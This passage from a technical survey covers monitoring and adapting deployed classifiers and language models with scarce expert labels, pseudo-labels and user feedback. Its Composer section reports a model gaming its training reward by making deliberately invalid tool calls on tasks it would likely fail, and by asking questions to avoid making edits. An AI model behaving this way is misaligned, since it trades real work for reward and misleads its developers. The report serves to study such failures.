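A system can monitor its inputs without labels and ask for labels when the inputs change, but such a change doesn't reliably show that the error rate has risen. Cao tested this on US census data with an income model trained in California, where its error rate was about 17.1%. The average inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differ from California's by comparable amounts, so a monitor that used only the inputs would treat the two alike. But the error rate falls to 14.9% in DC and rises to 27.8% in South Dakota.

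Cao's trigger therefore uses the inputs only to decide when to label. It divides the stream into blocks and compares the average input in each block with the original average. If they differ too much, it gets labels for every input in the next block and runs a betting test on those labels to decide whether to raise the alarm.

The next table gives the average delay in two tasks based on census data, one predicting income and the other travel time. In the first kind of change, the inputs shift and the error rate rises. In the second, the inputs stay the same and only the correct answers change. The numbers in brackets show how many of the 500 runs ended with the rule raising no alarm within 200,000 inputs.

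| Task and label budget | Inputs shift: trigger | Inputs shift: best label-only rule | Only answers change: trigger | Only answers change: label-only rule | Only answers change: both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 1% | 1,063–2,030 | 3.4–3.6 times as long | 136,060 (153) | 4,906 (0) | 9,614 (0) |
| Income, 0.2% | 1,245–2,230 | 12–13 times as long | 193,622 (458) | 18,957 (0) | 41,934 (4) |
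| Travel time, 0.2% | 858–1,051 | 18–19 times as long | 200,000 (500) | 42,502 (2) | 70,236 (49) |

When the inputs shift, the trigger avoids most of the wait between checks, so its delay hardly depends on the budget. When a regulator redefines a category but the reports look the same as before, the trigger is nearly useless. A combination of the trigger and a label-only rule detects the change in most runs, but takes longer than the label-only rule would with the whole budget.

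A harmless shift can make the trigger request almost every label. In DC, where the model did better than in California, the trigger requested at least 99.79% of all labels. The budget applies only to data like the original, so nothing limits labelling after a shift. If the organisation bought a new machine whose reports were easy to classify, such a trigger could send the experts nearly 10,000 reports a day. A hard cap would prevent that, but it would slow the detection of harmful shifts to the pace the experts can manage. The organisation could also adopt the new inputs as the reference once the labels show that the shift is harmless. Cao tested a variant that resets itself after such a confirmation, and it reduced labelling in DC.

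*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021) uses the inputs more cautiously. Its monitor checks the model at intervals and waits longer between checks when a signal computed from the inputs suggests that little has changed, but only if earlier labels have confirmed that the signal tracks the model's accuracy. In the paper's tests on data that changed over time in various ways, the monitor outperformed existing approaches. The paper's analysis assumes gradual change, and a previously reliable signal could miss a new kind of failure.

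Gradual change can also allow a monitor to estimate the missing labels. Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, do this in four steps:

1. They match each new batch of inputs to the previous one, pairing similar inputs so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible.
2. They follow the chain of matches back to the original labelled data, which gives every new input a probability for each label.
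3. They compare these estimated labels with the model's predictions to estimate its accuracy, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.
4. If the uncertainty exceeds 0.1, they ask for true labels for the inputs that contribute most to it.

In a synthetic test, two crescent-shaped classes slowly rotated over 100 steps. The model's average confidence differed from its true accuracy by a mean of 35 percentage points. The chain of matches reduced the gap to 10 points without new labels and to 2.3 points with them. Koebler and colleagues needed ten rounds of labelling, compared with 23 when they chose the inputs at random. Each round covered half a batch, so they labelled 5% of the stream in total, five times the incident classifier's budget.

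They also tested a model that classified yearbook portraits by gender, trained on pictures from 1930 to 1934. Its accuracy dropped sharply from 1966 and had partly recovered by 1996, probably in part because male students around 1980 wore their hair much as female students had in 1930. Only their method followed the drop, out of those they compared. Labels helped less on photographs with gradually increasing distortions, where they reduced the average gap from 5.4 to 4.9 points.

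The theoretical bound on the estimate's error grows with every step in the chain, so the method needs fresh labels from time to time. The method also assumes that similar inputs in neighbouring batches have similar labels. If a new definition suddenly changes the correct labels, the chain will carry the old ones forward, possibly with so little uncertainty that the method never triggers a request for new ones.

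### Monitoring with no labels, or with a few

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M that never asks for labels. It relies on disagreement between slightly different versions of the model:

1. They train a model whose last layer gives a distribution of possible outputs, so that each random draw acts like a slightly different version of the model.
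2. On ordinary inputs kept aside from training, they draw many versions and record the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main prediction. They repeat this many times to learn which values are normal.
3. In use, they compute the same maximum for a new set of inputs and raise the alarm if it exceeds 90% of the normal values.

The table shows how often D3M detected shifts that were known to harm the model, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

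| Dataset | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% ± 19 | 25% ± 28 | 69% ± 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (a newer set of small photographs) | 40% ± 10 | 45% ± 10 | 74% ± 12 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from other hospitals) | 89% ± 20 | 93% ± 5 | 99% ± 2 |

The results vary widely between runs, and on the heart records detection was lower with 20 inputs than with 10. An older method, Detectron, did better in six of the nine cases, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune models while the system is in use. D3M's 10% false-alarm rate applies to each set of inputs, so an operator who tested one set an hour would get more than two false alarms a day. D3M's guarantee of detecting harmful shifts depends on assumptions about the shift that an operator can't check without labels.

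A small number of labels removes the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the inputs that experts don't see, and use the experts' labels to correct its bias. In the simplest form,

estimated error = error by the second model's labels on unchecked inputs + (error by expert labels − error by the second model's labels) on checked inputs

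Suppose the second model disagrees with the classifier on 12% of the unchecked reports. On 100 checked reports, the two disagree on 14, while the experts find that the classifier made 11 mistakes. The estimated error rate is 12% + 11% − 14% = 9%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is bad, but it is less noisy when the second model is good, so the alarm comes sooner. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the weight on the second model's labels based on how well they have matched the experts' labels so far.

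At each step in the tests, the monitor received one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. The tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high. As noise gradually increased in a set of images, the model's error passed the limit at step 600. A monitor using only the expert labels raised the alarm at about step 800, and the combined monitor did so at about step 760. A monitor that used no labels never raised it. When a language model began to receive questions it couldn't answer, its error passed the limit at step 280. The label-only monitor raised the alarm at about step 530, and the combined monitor at about step 500. With labels for about 6% of the inputs, the combined monitor therefore shortened the delay by a modest 20% in the first case and 12% in the second.

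The alarm came somewhat earlier with a better second model. On the language task, it came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a small open model. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the monitored image model as its own second model, which brought the alarm forward from step 790 to about 760. For that test, they measured the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the label instead of counting mistakes, because the two top answers would always match.

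### When the monitored model keeps updating

Most of these methods assume that the monitored model stays the same. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model updates on unlabelled inputs. It starts from a test that Podkopaev and Ramdas developed for fixed models. The test computes a lower bound on the model's average error in use and an upper bound on its error on the original data, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so an operator can check it after every label.

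With labels, the limit on false alarms still holds for a model that updates. Schirmer and colleagues record the loss of whichever version of the model was in use at each step. They assume that the loss has a fixed range and that the inputs are independent, but nothing about the kind of shift or how the model updates. If the model also learns from the experts' answers, each spot check has to use the prediction the model made before it trained on that answer. Otherwise the check measures how well the model has memorised the label.

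Without labels, they use low confidence as a sign of error. They flag every prediction whose confidence is below a cut-off, and subtract the share of flagged but correct predictions on the original data. If they flag 18% of predictions in use, and 4% of the original predictions were flagged but correct, they infer an error rate of at least about 14%. This holds only if

false flags in use ≤ false flags on the original data + missed errors in use

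where each term is a share of all predictions and the two terms for use are averages over time. An update that makes the model underconfident could break the condition and cause false alarms. Self-training more often makes a model overconfident, which has a different effect. The missed errors increase, so the condition holds more easily, but fewer flags mean a lower bound on the error rate, and the monitor may never raise the alarm. Schirmer and colleagues recompute the cut-off for each version of the model, using labelled original data. This can correct for a general rise in confidence, but not for confident mistakes on a new kind of report, such as the "coupling alarm" ones.

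The other guarantees vary in how well they withstand updates.

| Method | If the monitored model updates |
|---|---|
| Betting test with restarts, as used by Cao | The limit on false alarms still holds. The bound on the delay assumes a fixed error rate before the change and another after it. |
| Stratified importance sampling (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro) | The estimate is valid for a batch of recorded predictions, but not for later versions of the model. |
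| Expert labels plus a second model (Zhang and colleagues) | The proof covers a fixed model. Zhang and colleagues leave test-time adaptation to future work. |
| MLDemon | The analysis covers a fixed model. An update could break the link between the input signal and accuracy. |
| Chain of matched batches (Koebler and colleagues) | The tests used fixed models. For images, the matching relies on the model's internal features, which updates would change. |
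| D3M | The normal range of disagreement belongs to one version, so each update would require a new calibration. |

Even a valid alarm can come late if the test uses the average error since monitoring began, as those of Schirmer and Zhang and their colleagues do. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 5% for 100 days and then a bad update raises it to 20%. The average since the start takes another 50 days to reach 10%. The tests of Cao and of Timans and colleagues concern the current error rate, so earlier good results don't offset recent errors. With restarts, the betting test needs about as many checks to detect a rise after 100 good days as on the first day.

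## Combining expert labels with cheaper, less reliable ones

With 100 expert labels a day, 99% of the incident reports never reach an expert. The system still has some evidence about them from the classifier's predictions, perhaps those of a second model, and how staff handle the reports they receive. Training on this evidence costs little, but each source has its own kind of error.

### The typical mistakes of each source

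Pseudo-labels repeat the classifier's own errors, as with the "coupling alarm" reports, so collecting more of them doesn't average the errors out.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that a stronger model's mistakes overlap with those of the model it judges. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions and had another model plant four kinds of error in them, such as swapping cause and effect, to produce 2,000 flawed answers. A reviser model rewrote each flawed answer twice, once with a user-style comment about the error and once without. A stronger model then compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. When only the revision made with the comment had fixed the error, the stronger model preferred it 80.9% of the time if the reviser was small, but only 54.6% of the time if it was large.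 Apparently, even a stronger model often misses the errors that a large model misses without help. On real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, but there the automatic test of whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators.

A second model is therefore least reliable on the inputs where the first one most needs help.

Labels inferred from user behaviour have a different weakness, because people often don't correct mistakes. Suppose staff can move an incident report to another category, and the system treats every report they leave alone as correct. If 1,000 of the day's 10,000 reports are misfiled and staff move 300 of them, those 300 corrections are probably good labels, but the system also treats the other 700 misfiled reports as correct.

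Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of chatbot conversations and found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users often praised a chatbot for answering an improper request instead of refusing it. In one collection, the praised answers also followed the lowest-quality requests, many of which were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules, but in the other they followed the highest-quality requests.

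A complaint can reflect a user's preference rather than an error, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

### Accept, query or discard

Before an update, a system can accept the weak label and train on it, query an expert, or discard the input, which means leaving it out of the update. (The classifier still files a discarded report, but doesn't learn from it.)

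At the earlier prices of €4 per expert label and €10 per misfiled report, the first "coupling alarm" report is worth a query. A report of a common kind with a top probability of 0.99 isn't worth one, because even if correcting a mistake on it would prevent nine similar ones later, the label is worth only 0.01 × 10 × €10, or €1. But its pseudo-label is almost certainly right, so the model can train on that instead. The one-off report with a top probability of 0.65 isn't worth a query either, and its pseudo-label has a 35% chance of being wrong, so the safest choice is to discard it.

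*Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to image classifiers with a cheaper kind of query, asking a person only whether the model's prediction is right. Its method, BiTTA, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. It queries the images whose predicted class has the lowest average probability. For the others, it accepts the prediction if the averaged network picks the same class as the ordinary one, and discards the image otherwise. Predictions that BiTTA accepts or the person confirms get a reward of 1, predictions the person rejects get −1, and discarded images get 0.

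Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and were wrong 12.7% of the time. A yes-or-no comparison took them 1.6 seconds, and they were wrong 0.8% of the time. A person could therefore answer about 730 yes-or-no questions in the time it takes to give 100 full labels. Such questions would save much less time for incident reports, because there are only three categories and people spend most of their time reading.

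The model also learns less from a "no" than from a full label. For the report that the classifier gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, one training step on "not an equipment fault" changes them to 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13, so the wrong answer is still the most probable. The same step on the expert's full label made the right answer the most probable, at 0.50. Even so, BiTTA was 13.3 percentage points more accurate on average than the methods Lee and colleagues compared it with, and on a benchmark of small corrupted images it beat SimATTA, which received full labels.

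### Querying before self-labelling

In work on data streams, training on pseudo-labels is usually called self-labelling. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget*, combine it with queries in a fixed order:

1. The classifier predicts a label for the new input.
2. If spending is below the budget and the query rule selects the input, an expert labels it and the classifier trains on that label.
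3. Otherwise, if the prediction is confident enough, the classifier trains on its own prediction.
4. If neither applies, the system discards the input.

Korycki and Krawczyk put queries before self-labelling because they assume that self-labelling needs expert labels to guide it, and that the system should therefore use its whole query budget. This order also lets experts catch some confident mistakes before the classifier trains on them, because the query rule, a randomised version of the variable-uncertainty rule, sometimes selects confident predictions.

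The cut-off for self-labelling can be fixed, at 0.95 for example, or depend on recent mistakes. One version accepts a prediction if

top probability ≥ tanh(2(ε + 1/C))

where ε is the recent error rate on labelled inputs, C is the number of classes, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. With three categories, the cut-off is 0.70 at an error rate of 10% and 0.90 at 40%. Queries favour doubtful inputs, so ε is probably too high, but this only makes the rule more cautious.

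Korycki and Krawczyk tested a rule that raises the cut-off when the classifier becomes less confident, using eight real streams. With one type of decision tree and a 1% budget, the rule improved accuracy over queries alone on four streams and reduced it on the other four. The changes ranged from a gain of 22.5 points on a stream of emails to a loss of 6.4 points on a stream of poker hands. With another type of tree, the rule raised accuracy on the emails from below 30% to nearly 90%. But the emails belong to only two classes, so the baseline was worse than guessing and easy to beat.

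Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2023), in *Combining self-labeling and demand based active learning for non-stationary data streams*, got the opposite result on what appears to be the same collection of 9,324 emails. Their classifier compares each new input with the five most similar of the last 100 examples it trained on. The table also includes a synthetic stream in which two classes move until they overlap completely.

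| Training | Expert labels (emails / synthetic) | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on overlapping classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every true label | All | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Self-labels only | 0 / 0 | 28.5% | 56.0% |
| Queries only, 1% budget | 84 / 18 | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Queries and self-labels, 1% | 84 / 18 | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| Queries only, 5% budget | 420 / 90 | 93.3% | 86.3% |
| Queries and self-labels, 5% | 420 / 90 | 80.5% | 69.5% |
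| Self-labels, queries on demand | 48 / 30 | 85.7% | 61.1% |

Self-labels made the results worse at both budgets. When experts are queried rarely, self-labels probably push most of the expert labels out of the 100 stored examples, so the classifier compares new emails with its own earlier guesses. Giving more weight to expert labels and recent examples raised email accuracy from 29.2% to 55.7% at the 1% budget, but expert labels alone still did far better.

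Vaquet and colleagues also explain that self-labels should work when each class forms a group of similar inputs that moves gradually and stays apart from the other groups, because a model can then follow each group as it moves. On synthetic streams like this, training on self-labels alone reached 99.1% accuracy, as high as training on every true label. Once two groups merge, the model can no longer use the inputs to distinguish their classes, so it needs new expert labels.

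The last row of the table is their own method, which reverses the order. It trains on any prediction above a confidence cut-off and queries uncertain inputs only after average confidence has dropped. It worked well on the emails but badly on the overlapping classes, presumably because the classifier remained confident about many wrong answers. A variant that queried the next 20 inputs regardless of confidence reached 80.0% on those classes with about 232 labels, but plain queries did better with 90.

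Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for their combination of queries and self-training. If the classes are separable, their method's regret over T inputs grows like T^(2/3), the best possible rate even with every label. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term, α*T, where α is small if the data are nearly separable. At a million inputs, T^(2/3) is 1% of T, and this share shrinks as T grows. On a long stream, the bound therefore depends mostly on how much the classes overlap.

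### CPATTA

These stream methods compare the model's confidence with a cut-off, without knowing how often predictions at that confidence are right. Conformal prediction can link the two. It needs n labelled inputs that the model hasn't trained on, called a calibration set, and works as follows:

1. For each calibration input, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
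2. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off τ. Here α is the error rate that the operator accepts.
3. For a new input, list every label whose score is at most τ.

With 99 calibration reports and α = 10%, τ is the 90th smallest score. If τ is 0.75, the list includes every category with a probability of at least 0.25. A longer list indicates greater uncertainty. For example, a report with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gets one category, and a report with 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 gets two. If new reports come from the same distribution as the calibration reports, the list contains the correct category between 90% and 91% of the time.

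The guarantee fails after a shift, which is when test-time adaptation is needed. Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *CPATTA*, therefore use conformal prediction mainly to rank inputs. For each batch, their method does the following:

1. It gives each label a score between 0 and 1 that is higher the further the label lies within the cut-off, and averages this over the K most probable labels. The result is the input's certainty.
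2. It computes the certainty twice, once with the current model and once with the original one.
3. It queries the inputs with the lowest certainty under the current model.
4. It accepts pseudo-labels for the inputs with the highest certainty under the original model, whose confidence self-training can't have inflated.
5. It discards the rest.

If a detector finds that the inputs come from a new domain, CPATTA temporarily makes more queries.

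When K is above 1, the certainty formula can give a clear report a lower certainty than an ambiguous one. With K = 2, τ = 0.75 and a smoothing constant of 0.1, the report split between 0.50 and 0.45 has a certainty of 0.90, while a clear report with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has a certainty of 0.55. CPATTA would therefore send the clear report to the expert.

CPATTA adapts τ after a shift by measuring how often the list contains the current model's own prediction, then adjusting the weight of the calibration data to bring this share towards 1 − α. The share is a substitute for how often the list contains the correct label, which can't be measured without labels. Shi and colleagues later compared the two and found correlations above 0.98, but the share could correlate this strongly and still always be too high. If the model becomes confidently wrong, its predictions will still be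 in the list, so the share won't reveal the problem.

CPATTA first updates the parameters using the expert labels, then computes a new gradient from the pseudo-labels and updates the parameters again. Each update has its own learning rate, so the operator can give expert labels a strong effect and pseudo-labels a weak one. EATTA instead balances the two within a single step.

Shi and colleagues tested CPATTA on PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches), VLCS (four photo collections) and Tiny-ImageNet-C (small corrupted images in 200 classes). The budget was 300 labels each for PACS and VLCS, and 3,000 for Tiny-ImageNet-C.

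| | PACS | VLCS | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best earlier active method | 67.9% | 62.8% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy of CPATTA | 75.3% | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| With random selection | 68.2% | 55.6% | 32.0% |
| With one joint update | 69.5% | 57.0% | 28.3% |
| Queried images that the model had wrong | 66% | 62% | 90% |
| Accepted pseudo-labels that were right | 94% | 85% | 48% |

CPATTA beat the best earlier method by 7.4 points on PACS, but only by 2.2 and 1.5 on the other two datasets. Updating the model separately on expert labels and pseudo-labels added 6 to 8 points. The selection rule added about as much on PACS and VLCS, but less than half as much on Tiny-ImageNet-C. More than half of the accepted pseudo-labels on Tiny-ImageNet-C were wrong, which may be why combining them with expert labels in one update hurt performance so much there.

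CPATTA also needs 250 to 600 labelled images from the original domain for calibration, which don't count towards the budget. Shi and colleagues let the other active methods train on the same images to check whether the extra data explained CPATTA's lead. The best of those methods still reached only 67.7% on PACS.

### CARE

CPATTA queries an input when the model seems likely to be wrong. CARE, which Wang and colleagues propose for language models, also accounts for how much a wrong label would distort the update.

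The model writes eight answers to each maths problem. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training then uses its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Wang and colleagues calculate the advantages with the true label (a₁ to a₈) and with the majority vote (ã₁ to ã₈). The distance between the two lists is the corrective advantage gap:

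gap = √[(a₁ − ã₁)² + … + (a₈ − ã₈)²]

In one example, the model has to work out how many games a player lost. The answers 3 and 4 tie for the most votes and 3 is chosen, but the right answer is 6.

| Answer | Times given | Advantage with the vote | Advantage with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.73 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.58 | 2.65 |
| Anything else, or no answer | 5 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

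The gap is 4.41. Training on the vote would make the only correct answer less likely.

The gap is zero when the vote is right. When none of the eight answers is right, the true label gives every answer an advantage of zero, and the gap is 2.83. Buying that label prevents a harmful update but gives the model nothing to learn from. When the vote is wrong but at least one other answer is right, the gap is between 4 and 5.66. Ranking problems by their gap therefore puts first those the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong.

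Wang and colleagues also prove that a larger gap lowers the limit on how closely the two updates can agree in direction. In the simplest case, where all the answers affect the parameters equally strongly and independently, the cosine of the angle between the updates is 1 − gap²/16. For the example this is −0.22, so the updates are about 103 degrees apart and partly oppose each other. In other cases, the limit can be much looser.

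Calculating the gap requires the true label, so CARE has to predict it before deciding whether to buy one. It uses two small classifiers, which look at how the answers are distributed, how long they are, and the language model's internal signals:

1. The first classifier estimates the probability that the vote is right. CARE accepts the votes with the highest probabilities and multiplies their advantages by that probability, so less certain votes have less effect.
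2. For the remaining problems, the second classifier estimates how many of the outvoted answers are right. Each possible number implies a certain gap, so the estimates give an expected gap. CARE buys true labels for the problems where this is largest.
3. It discards everything else.

For the larger models, CARE accepts a quarter of the votes. With a 20% labelling budget, a batch of 64 problems splits into 16 accepted, about 13 labelled and about 35 discarded. The new labels also train the two classifiers. But after a warm-up period, CARE requests labels only for problems whose votes the first classifier doesn't rate as reliable. That classifier then gets no further evidence about the votes it rates most reliable, so it would be sensible to check a few accepted votes at random.

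The next table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model. The methods that make queries have a 20% budget, and all of them except CARE use majority votes for the other 80% of problems.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random queries | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
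| Highest-entropy queries | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, random queries did slightly worse than no queries, while CARE achieved 88% of the improvement over majority votes that true labels for every problem would have brought. With the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE achieved only 55%.

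CARE also beat queries chosen by the true gap, which no operator could know in advance. This is likely because the true-gap method still trains on all the remaining votes, while CARE discards most of them. When Wang and colleagues removed the pseudo-labelled problems from the random, entropy and true-gap methods, and from one that queries low-probability answers, all four improved despite training on only a fifth of the problems. CARE still did better than most of them, but choosing the right problems to label accounts for less of its lead than it appears from the table. Well-chosen pseudo-labels do seem to help a little, because CARE did worse on all three models without its accepted votes.

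Discarding votes mattered even more on logic puzzles. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 12.4% of them before training, 9.4% after training on majority votes, 10.5% with random queries, and 91.0% with CARE. Training on true labels for every puzzle gave 92.7%. For the smallest model, Wang and colleagues set CARE to accept no votes, so the model trained only on true labels for a fifth of the puzzles. It solved 21.0%, compared with 20.9% after training on true labels for all of them. An operator should therefore test training on the expert labels alone before trying anything more complicated.

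Wang and colleagues score each method by the best version of the model it produces at any point in training. An operator would need more labels to find that version. The six maths benchmarks contain 1,304 problems with known answers, in addition to the roughly 3,500 labels that a 20% budget allows for the training problems. This scoring also overstates the results of methods that later collapse, because an operator who didn't know when to stop training would end up with a worse model than the one scored. CARE's training was more stable, so an operator using it should lose less by stopping at the wrong time.

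### Learning from what users accept

Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether people accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

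0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on later suggestions.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and rejections must have fallen considerably. With an old accept rate of 30%, for example, they would have fallen by about 30%. Fewer rejected suggestions make the tool less distracting, but they don't show that the model writes better code.

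A programmer may accept a code suggestion and find a bug in it a week later, and rejections can be even less reliable as labels. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, modelled on Cursor's, that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes any other edit, so stopping to think for 11 seconds counts as a rejection. When the model shows no suggestion, the system can't learn whether one would have been useful.

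Written complaints contain more information, but it is unclear how much they help in training. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, and compared training with and without the content of the complaints. The content helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such tests underrate user feedback because AI judges overlook the errors that feedback fixes. In their own test with planted errors, a comment that described the problem, or at least said there was one, raised the share of errors fixed from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large one. However, this test measured how much a comment improves the answer it refers to, and a model trained on such comments may not do better on new questions.

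A model can also learn to earn rewards without doing what users want. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which concerns Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples brought no penalty. The developers fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Discarding examples is therefore risky when the model's behaviour determines which ones are discarded.

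In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Without a change to the reward, it would have made fewer and fewer edits. The developers noticed the problem because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

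## Updating the model from few, late or mistaken answers

Because reports share parameters, even a correct expert label can change the model's predictions on reports that nobody has checked.

### How one correct label can cause mistakes

Suppose a classifier gives each phrase a weight and uses the sum of the weights in a report to calculate the probability of staff error rather than equipment fault. It calculates a 0.10 probability of staff error for a report that mentions a "coupling alarm" during the "night shift", but an expert labels the report a staff error. The update raises the weights of both phrases by the step size times 0.9, the difference between 1 and the calculated probability. This also raises the probability of staff error for reports that mention "night shift" and a "worn belt", which really are equipment faults.

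| | Probability of staff error: coupling alarm (correct answer: staff error) | Probability of staff error: worn belt (correct answer: equipment fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the label | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| One step of size 2 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| One step of size 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Three steps of size 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Four steps of size 0.5, each with a stored worn-belt report | 0.54 | 0.32 |

The large step corrects the labelled report but makes the classifier get the others wrong. If 200 worn-belt reports arrive each day, one correct label causes 200 mistakes a day. Small steps only delay these mistakes, because "night shift" has gained too much weight by the time the classifier gets the labelled report right. In the last row, the classifier also trains on an old worn-belt report at every step, which holds down the weight of "night shift" while the weight of "coupling alarm" keeps rising.

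### Smaller and fewer updates

A low learning rate limits how far any one label can move the model, but also slows adaptation. EATTA's loss balancing and CPATTA's separate learning rates serve a similar purpose.

Taking more update steps on each batch can also make the model less accurate. Tent normally takes one step per batch. In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) compared one step with ten on a classifier trained on photographs and then adapted to paintings, cartoons and sketches. After adapting, the classifier recognised 97.6% of the photographs with one step per batch and 62.6% with ten. Its accuracy on the sketches was 44.7% with one step and 20.2% with ten.

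Letting a label change only some of the parameters also protects the model. WISE-ATTA's label-free updates change only the network's normalisation parameters. An expert's label also changes the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. When Huzaifa and colleagues let labels change deeper parts of ResNet-50 instead, the error rose consistently, and in a vision transformer the results became erratic. They suggest that a single label can distort features the network learned in its original training. But the last layer can only recombine features that the network already computes, so if the other layers do not encode a phrase that matters for a new machine, more labels will not make the model use it.

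A system can also update less often. With labels for one batch in five, WISE-ATTA normally minimises entropy on the other four. Skipping those four updates raised its average error over ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K only from 55.7% to 55.8%. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-K, the error fell from 66.2% to 65.7%. Skipping updates saves computation and gives the model fewer chances to train on its own mistakes. However, WISE-ATTA still minimised entropy on the batches with a label, so the test doesn't show that labels alone are enough. Each dataset also contains a single shift, and a model that updates on one batch in five might respond too slowly to frequent shifts.

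### Replay and SimATTA

Replay means training on stored examples along with new ones, as in the last row of the table above. SimATTA, the method of Gui and colleagues, keeps two kinds of example. Inputs with expert labels help it adapt, and inputs that look familiar to the original model protect what that model already knew. For each batch, it does the following:

1. A frozen copy of the original model classifies every input. If the entropy is below a very low threshold, such as 0.001, SimATTA stores the input with the frozen model's answer as its label. With two classes, this corresponds to a top probability of about 0.9999.
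2. Inputs on which the current model's entropy is above 0.01 become candidates for a query.
3. SimATTA groups the candidates with the inputs that experts have already labelled, so that similar ones fall into the same cluster. An old input counts for more the more inputs it has come to represent.
4. If a cluster contains no labelled input, SimATTA queries the candidate nearest its centre.
5. It trains on both stores until the loss has stopped falling for more than five steps.

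The third and fourth steps prevent the experts from labelling near-copies of the same input. The original data needn't be available, because inputs with confident predictions replace it.

Gui and colleagues derive limits on the error for two-class problems. They compare the trained model with the best possible one for each kind of data:

extra error on new data ≤ wA + B√(w²/λ + (1 − w)²/(1 − λ))

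extra error on original data ≤ (1 − w)A + B√(w²/λ + (1 − w)²/(1 − λ))

Here λ is the share of stored examples that stand in for the original data, and w is their weight in training. A grows as the new data differ more from the original data, and B shrinks as the number of examples grows. The square root is smallest, at 1, when w equals λ.

Suppose half the examples stand in for the original data, A is 20 percentage points and B is 10. With w = 0.5, both limits are 20 points. Lowering w to 0.2 reduces the limit on new data to 15.7 points but raises the limit on the original data to 27.7. Gui and colleagues generally set w equal to λ and warn that the model may forget if λ is below 0.5.

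The theory is more useful for explaining this trade-off than for guaranteeing an error rate. It requires at least about as many examples as the model's VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the model can fit arbitrary labels. A full neural network would need far more than a few hundred examples. Gui and colleagues argue that a pretrained network behaves like a much less flexible model during fine-tuning, and their experiments give some support for this. Reducing the theoretical limit on error also doesn't guarantee that the error itself will fall.

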